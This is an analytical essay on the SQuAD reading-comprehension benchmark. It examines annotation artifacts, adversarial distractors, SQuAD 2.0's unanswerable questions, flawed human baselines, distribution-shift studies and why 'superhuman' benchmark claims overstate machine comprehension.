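Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found clear patterns in the wording crowdworkers used when writing another kind of language test. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether, given the first, the second must be true, might be true or must be false. To create the data, crowdworkers saw a sentence such as "Two dogs are running through a field" and wrote one new sentence of each kind. For false sentences they often used words like "nobody" and "never", and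 for true ones they replaced specific words with general ones like "animal".

A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence chose the right label 67 percent of the time on SNLI, a dataset from 2015, and about 53 percent of the time on MultiNLI, a later one with more varied texts. Always guessing the most common label would have been right about 35 percent of the time. Gururangan and colleagues then retested three strong systems on the SNLI examples this classifier had missed. The best one labeled 72.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 86.5 percent on the full test.

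*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) tested whether QANet, a leading SQuAD system of that year, needed both the question and the paragraph to answer correctly. QANet scored 79.1 F1 with both intact, 4.0 when the useful information was removed from the paragraph, and 14.8 when it was removed from the question. On one part of the Children's Book Test, by contrast, a different network did better without the story than with it. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed".

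The format partly explains why systems did poorly without the paragraph, since a system that has to select its answer from the text has little to go on when the text is missing. For the test without the paragraph, Kaushik and Lipton scattered the possible answers among random words.

The score from the paragraph alone is also better than it looks. SQuAD has about 4.6 questions per paragraph, so a system that can't see the question can be right at most about 22 percent of the time, unless several questions share an answer. QANet's EM was 10.9, half of that maximum, so it had evidently learned something about which phrases crowdworkers tend to ask about. This artifact is far too small, though, to explain scores above 80.

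The 2018 systems therefore used both the question and the paragraph, but Jia and Liang's experiment casts doubt on how much they understood of either.

### The dispute over "comprehension"

Some of the dispute in January 2018 was about the meaning of "reading comprehension". Rajpurkar and colleagues had defined it as "the ability to read text and then answer questions about it". By that definition, a system that answers the questions comprehends the text. Researchers had long used the term for this task, but newspaper readers took it to mean what it means in school. Yoav Goldberg told The Verge that SQuAD was never meant as a realistic assessment of reading comprehension "in the popular sense".

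Critics also made the more substantial complaint that a high score did not show comprehension. In posts reproduced in The Next Web's *Reading robots aren't here to threaten your jobs* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that SQuAD shows "machines can highlight relevant passages in text, not that they understand those passages". Liang compared the systems to a student who does well on tests "without recognizing any of the subject material". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the Valley News that the systems were "brittle", because small changes to a paragraph led to very bad behavior, and that they were even worse at drawing conclusions from two sentences. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, said in the same report that readers draw on a great deal of knowledge about the world that isn't in the paragraph.

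However, finding the relevant words is part of reading, and people who want to know when someone was born also scan for a date. If they find two, they have to read the sentences to choose between them. People could nearly always do that in Jia and Liang's experiment, while SLQA+ often could not. Marcus's contrast is still a little too strong, because SLQA+ had a partial and unreliable grasp of the text, but a better one than earlier systems. With a distractor in the paragraph, it scored an F1 of 64.2, well above their average of 46.6.

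Extraction can also be useful without full understanding. The Verge gave the examples of search engines and tools that go through long documents for lawyers and doctors. Microsoft said it used similar models in its search engine Bing, and Alibaba said it used the technology for customer service. Despite his criticism, Liang expected such systems to be "really useful" and saw the question of whether computers can understand as separate. Full Fact called the result an academic milestone, not a practical one.

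Usefulness and comprehension are harder to separate than Liang suggested. Someone who asks a search engine for a date of birth doesn't care how it found the right one. But a legal file may contain several contracts with similar names, dates and sums, and a doctor's records may cover several patients with the same illness. These documents already contain near-matches like the ones AddSent inserted, and a system that can't tell them from the answer can return the wrong contract or patient.

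## SQuAD 2.0 and later comparisons with human readers

In June 2018, five months after the announcements, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang of Stanford released SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. About half of the test questions are of this kind, and a system that always returns the most promising span gets them wrong.

### Questions that only look answerable

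Crowdworkers wrote the new questions about the same Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for. The workers also saw the old questions, which encouraged them to write similar ones.

One paragraph, from the article on the Endangered Species Act, lists earlier laws, including "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and, right after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't include the name. A system that looks for a title near the words "1937 treaty" will find "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which the worker had marked as the plausible wrong answer. A system gets full marks on both EM and F1 if it abstains, and zero if it gives any answer.

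Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tested three networks that estimate the probability that a question has no answer and give no answer when the estimate exceeds a set threshold. The best scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, against 89.5 for people. The same design had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1, only 5.4 points below people. Even 66.3 overstates the network's ability, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions have no answer and a program that never answered would score 48.9.

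The training set included 43,498 unanswerable questions, so a lack of examples does not explain the result. The network scored 89.6 F1 on the development set when Jia and Liang's word-swapping rules generated the unanswerable questions, but 67.6 when crowdworkers wrote them. Networks in 2018 could learn to recognize unanswerable questions generated by one program, but they had far more trouble with the variety of plausible ones that people write.

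Alibaba's system also fell further behind people on SQuAD 2.0. The leaderboard on Stanford University's *Stanford Question Answering Dataset* page lists a single SLQA+ network under August 28, 2018, with an F1 of 74.4, which is 15 points below people. In January, the best single SLQA+ network had been 4 points below people on SQuAD 1.1.

The new unanswerable questions may have introduced artifacts of their own. Crowdworkers wrote them separately from the answerable ones and with a different aim, so the wording could reveal whether a question was answerable. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang sorted 100 unanswerable questions by hand and found that nine added or removed a negation, as in "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?", and 20 used an antonym. "Never" was also one of the words that signaled false sentences in the inference datasets that Gururangan and colleagues studied.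 A system that had learned such patterns could guess when to abstain without reading the paragraph. None of Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang's main experiments hid the paragraph from a system, so they don't measure how much these patterns would help.

In the same sample, seven of the 100 questions marked unanswerable did have an answer in the paragraph, and a careful reader who found it would get no credit. If that rate holds for the whole test, these errors alone would lower a perfect reader's score by about 3 points.

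### A human score by majority vote

Stanford hired additional crowdworkers to set the new human score and suggested one minute per question, more than twice the time allowed in 2016. The workers gave an average of 4.8 answers per question, and the most common answer counted as the human one. Ties went to an answer over an abstention and to a shorter answer over a longer one. The human score was 86.831 EM and 89.452 F1.

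The new workers apparently had not supplied the reference answers. If so, Stanford no longer had to remove a reference before marking the human answer. Because that answer was decided by a majority vote of about five people, it is reasonable to compare it with an ensemble such as Alibaba's, which combined 15 networks. But a system that scores below the majority vote might still beat a typical person working alone.

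Exact highlighting also matters less on SQuAD 2.0, because half the questions have no answer in the passage to highlight. The gap between human EM and F1 scores is 8.9 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 2.6 points on SQuAD 2.0.

### When systems passed the listed human scores

In January 2018, people were still ahead on F1. On September 26, Microsoft's nlnet became the first leaderboard entry to pass the human F1 on SQuAD 1.1. A version from earlier that month had fallen short by 0.019 points. Nine days later, Google's BERT beat the human score by a much wider margin.

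| Entry | Leaderboard date | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SQuAD 1.1** | | | |
| Human performance score | – | 82.304 | 91.221 |
| Microsoft, nlnet (ensemble) | September 26, 2018 | 85.954 | 91.677 |
| Google, BERT (ensemble) | October 5, 2018 | 87.433 | 93.160 |
| LG, ANNA (single network) | July 24, 2021 | 90.622 | 95.719 |
| **SQuAD 2.0** | | | |
| Human performance score | – | 86.831 | 89.452 |
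| HIT and iFLYTEK, BERT + DAE + AoA (ensemble) | March 20, 2019 | 87.147 | 89.474 |
| Ricoh, IE-Net (ensemble) | June 4, 2021 | 90.939 | 93.214 |

A system that beat the human score on SQuAD 1.1 could still trail humans on SQuAD 2.0. In the same month that nlnet took the lead on SQuAD 1.1, a single nlnet network scored 77.1 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, 12 points below the human score.

The joint laboratory of HIT and iFLYTEK nevertheless passed both human scores in March 2019, nine months after SQuAD 2.0's release, by 28 questions on EM and 0.02 points on F1. Like the leads of January 2018, these were smaller than one standard error. By June 2021, an entry from the Japanese company Ricoh led people by 364 exact matches, about 11 standard errors, which chance could not plausibly explain. It was still in first place in May 2024.

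The leaderboard therefore shows that systems came to outscore Stanford's crowdworkers on both versions. Stanford never tested whether the systems had caught up with people who were trying hard and knew the rules.

### Readers who had practiced

Miller, Krauth and colleagues tested human readers for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). Three of the researchers, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, took the test themselves. They each answered 500 practice questions from the training set and checked their answers against the reference answers to learn how much detail SQuAD expects. Each then answered about 1,000 questions from the SQuAD 1.1 development set.

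The three readers averaged 95.1 F1, nearly 4 points above Stanford's human score. XLNet, then the best system on the leaderboard, also scored 95.1. On exact match (EM), the metric behind the 2018 claims, the readers scored 89.1, 88.7 and 90.5, an average of 89.4. XLNet scored 89.9, which is within the margin of error of each reader's score.

Microsoft's and Alibaba's January 2018 systems scored 82.7 and 82.4 EM, about 7 points below the average of these three readers and 6 below the weakest of them. Both systems' F1 scores were more than 6 points below the readers'.

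The size of that gap is uncertain for two reasons. The readers were researchers with an interest in the outcome, so their scores show what people can achieve on the test rather than typical performance. They also answered development questions, while the systems' scores come from the hidden test. In 2016, Stanford's human EM was 3.3 points higher on the development questions than on the test. Subtracting that difference from the readers' average would still leave them more than 3 points ahead of Microsoft's system.

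Not all of the improvement over the crowdworkers' 82.3 can be credited to better reading, either. The readers had practice and a motive to do well, and their answers were presumably scored against the full list of reference answers, since none of those was their own. The study doesn't separate the effects of these factors. The systems already had practice and were already scored against the full list.

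XLNet's leaderboard entry is dated May 21, 2019. On this evidence, a system first matched practiced readers on SQuAD 1.1 about sixteen months after the headlines said machines had overtaken people.

### New questions from Wikipedia

The systems' match with human readers could have been misleading if years of submissions had fitted them to one set of questions. Every team saw its scores and could keep whichever version did best. Some of those versions would have done well by luck, so the leaderboard would overstate how well they perform on new questions.

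To check this, Miller and colleagues repeated the original procedure. They drew 48 unused articles from Stanford's list of 10,000, used the text as it stood around June 2016, and paid crowdworkers to write and answer questions with the original instructions and interface. They then ran more than 100 systems from the leaderboard on the 7,938 new questions.

The systems' F1 fell by only 1.5 points on average, and their order barely changed. The newer systems kept nearly all of their advantage over the older ones, but they should have lost most of it if luck had produced the later gains. The best systems lost a little more than the weakest. XLNet, for instance, dropped 2.7 points, but so did the human readers, which suggests that the new questions or their reference answers were slightly rougher. The repeated submissions by Alibaba and Microsoft are therefore not a good reason to dismiss their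 scores.

This experiment gives another reason to distrust EM as a measure of human readers. The same three readers, working on the same kind of text, averaged 89.4 EM on Stanford's questions and 83.7 on the new ones. The new crowdworkers had probably highlighted answers less predictably, since the readers themselves had not become worse. XLNet's score fell by a similar amount, to 84.2, so the gap between people and the system changed little even though the human score fell by almost 6 points.

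### The same readers on other texts

Miller and colleagues built three more test sets in the same way, from New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. These sets test how well systems handle distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of text a system is trained and tested on. None of the texts were written to confuse a machine, as Jia and Liang's distractors were.

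The systems tested did not include SLQA+ or r-net+. The closest substitute is Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, an ensemble from two Chinese universities that entered the leaderboard on February 2, 2018, with 82.3 EM and 88.5 F1, almost the same scores as SLQA+ and r-net+. All figures below are F1.

| | SQuAD 1.1 | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average of three | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
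| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader (2018) | 88.5 | 86.5 | 84.1 | 74.2 | 70.1 |
| XLNet (2019) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Delphi (2019) | 94.7 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |

Human readers scored 3 points lower on product reviews than on Wikipedia passages, while the 2018 ensemble scored 18 points lower, leaving it 22 points behind them. XLNet, which had matched human readers on the original test, was 10 points behind on the reviews.

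XLNet is a poor example because something specific seems to have gone wrong with it. Its EM fell by about 40 points on New York Times articles, while a variant called XLNet-123 scored 92.8 F1. Miller and colleagues standardized the punctuation and special characters, but this didn't help. Delphi is a fairer comparison. Its developers had trained it on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets, and it outscored every other system on all three new kinds of text. It still trailed people by about 4 points on both Reddit and Amazon.

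Harder questions don't seem to explain most of the systems' losses on the reviews and posts. These questions did more often require general knowledge to connect them to the text. But Miller and colleagues predicted from the mix of answer types that systems would lose 2 to 3 points on Reddit, and the average loss was 14. Differences in grammar and in the reasoning required explained little more. People's scores also held steady, which suggests the questions weren't much harder.

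A better defense of the systems is that most had trained only on Wikipedia, whereas the three readers had presumably been reading online reviews for years. This is a fair explanation of why the systems failed, and Delphi's results support it. But it doesn't justify the headlines' claim that machines read better than people, which wasn't limited to encyclopedia articles.

In this study, SQuAD was a good test for comparing systems with each other but a poor one for comparing them with people. Systems with higher SQuAD scores generally did better on every other kind of text as well. Each additional point of F1 on SQuAD corresponded to about 1.4 more points on the Amazon reviews. Anyone choosing between two systems could therefore use the leaderboard with some confidence, although Wang and Bansal's two versions of one network show that it can mislead. But a person who scored 95.1 on SQuAD could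 be expected to read a product review about as well as an encyclopedia, while XLNet, with the same score, could not.

### Human scores on other benchmarks

Researchers have questioned the human scores on other language tests besides SQuAD. Tedeschi and colleagues, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, also examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests. The best systems outscored people on six of the ten, but on most of the tests people and systems had not answered the same questions. The human score for BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, came from 100 questions, about 3 percent of those the systems answered. Pay for the people who answered ranged from $3.60 an hour on one test to $23.75 on others, and for some tests it is unknown.

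They also point to errors in the answer keys. A system can learn from the training data which patterns tend to go with a mistaken answer and get credit for repeating the mistake, while a person who has not seen those data can only give the right answer and be marked wrong. The mislabeled questions in SQuAD 2.0 could give systems this advantage, since the systems had trained on tens of thousands of questions produced by the same method. Part of the 2021 systems' lead may therefore come from matching crowdworkers' errors, though nobody has measured how much.

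Tedeschi and colleagues recommend training and paying people properly, publishing each person's answers, and renewing test questions periodically. They concede that their criticism does not prove people are better, which would take experiments under fair conditions. The Berkeley study comes close to such an experiment, but only for one type of question and systems up to 2020.

SQuAD offers little guidance on how newer systems compare with human readers. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which ChatGPT did 20 percent worse on SQuAD 2.0 than the best specialized systems. ChatGPT had not been trained on the dataset, so its score partly reflects unfamiliarity with where SQuAD answers are expected to start and end, a handicap the crowdworkers also had in 2016. The result is also a poor guide to the much stronger models of 2026. In May 2024, the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard listed no chatbots,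 and its most recent entries were modest systems from September 2023. Specialized networks were already above the human score in 2019, so an even higher score would be little help in judging whether a current model reads better than a person.

Developers have moved on to tests of broader abilities such as reasoning, where it is harder to say what a score means. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded how each paper defined and measured the ability it was about:

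| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares systems with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses exact matching for at least some scores | 81.3% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

These shares are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. The 53.4 percent figure is also generous, because Bean and colleagues counted papers that only suggested their design was closer to what users want. That is a much weaker argument for validity than an experiment like Miller's.

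The low share of human baselines is less worrying than it looks, because a benchmark that only ranks systems doesn't need a human baseline, and a bad baseline can do more harm than none, as SQuAD's did. The scarcity of statistical tests is harder to excuse, since a standard error takes one line of arithmetic.

The word "superhuman" still has a modest technical meaning, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes as scoring above the average human accuracy on a benchmark's questions. Kearns notes that researchers often report such scores as if they were the ability itself, and instead proposes estimating abilities from many benchmarks at once and checking whether the estimates predict scores on tests left out of the calculation. For reading, this would mean checking whether a system's results on encyclopedia questions predict how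 it handles reviews, contracts or medical records before calling the result comprehension.
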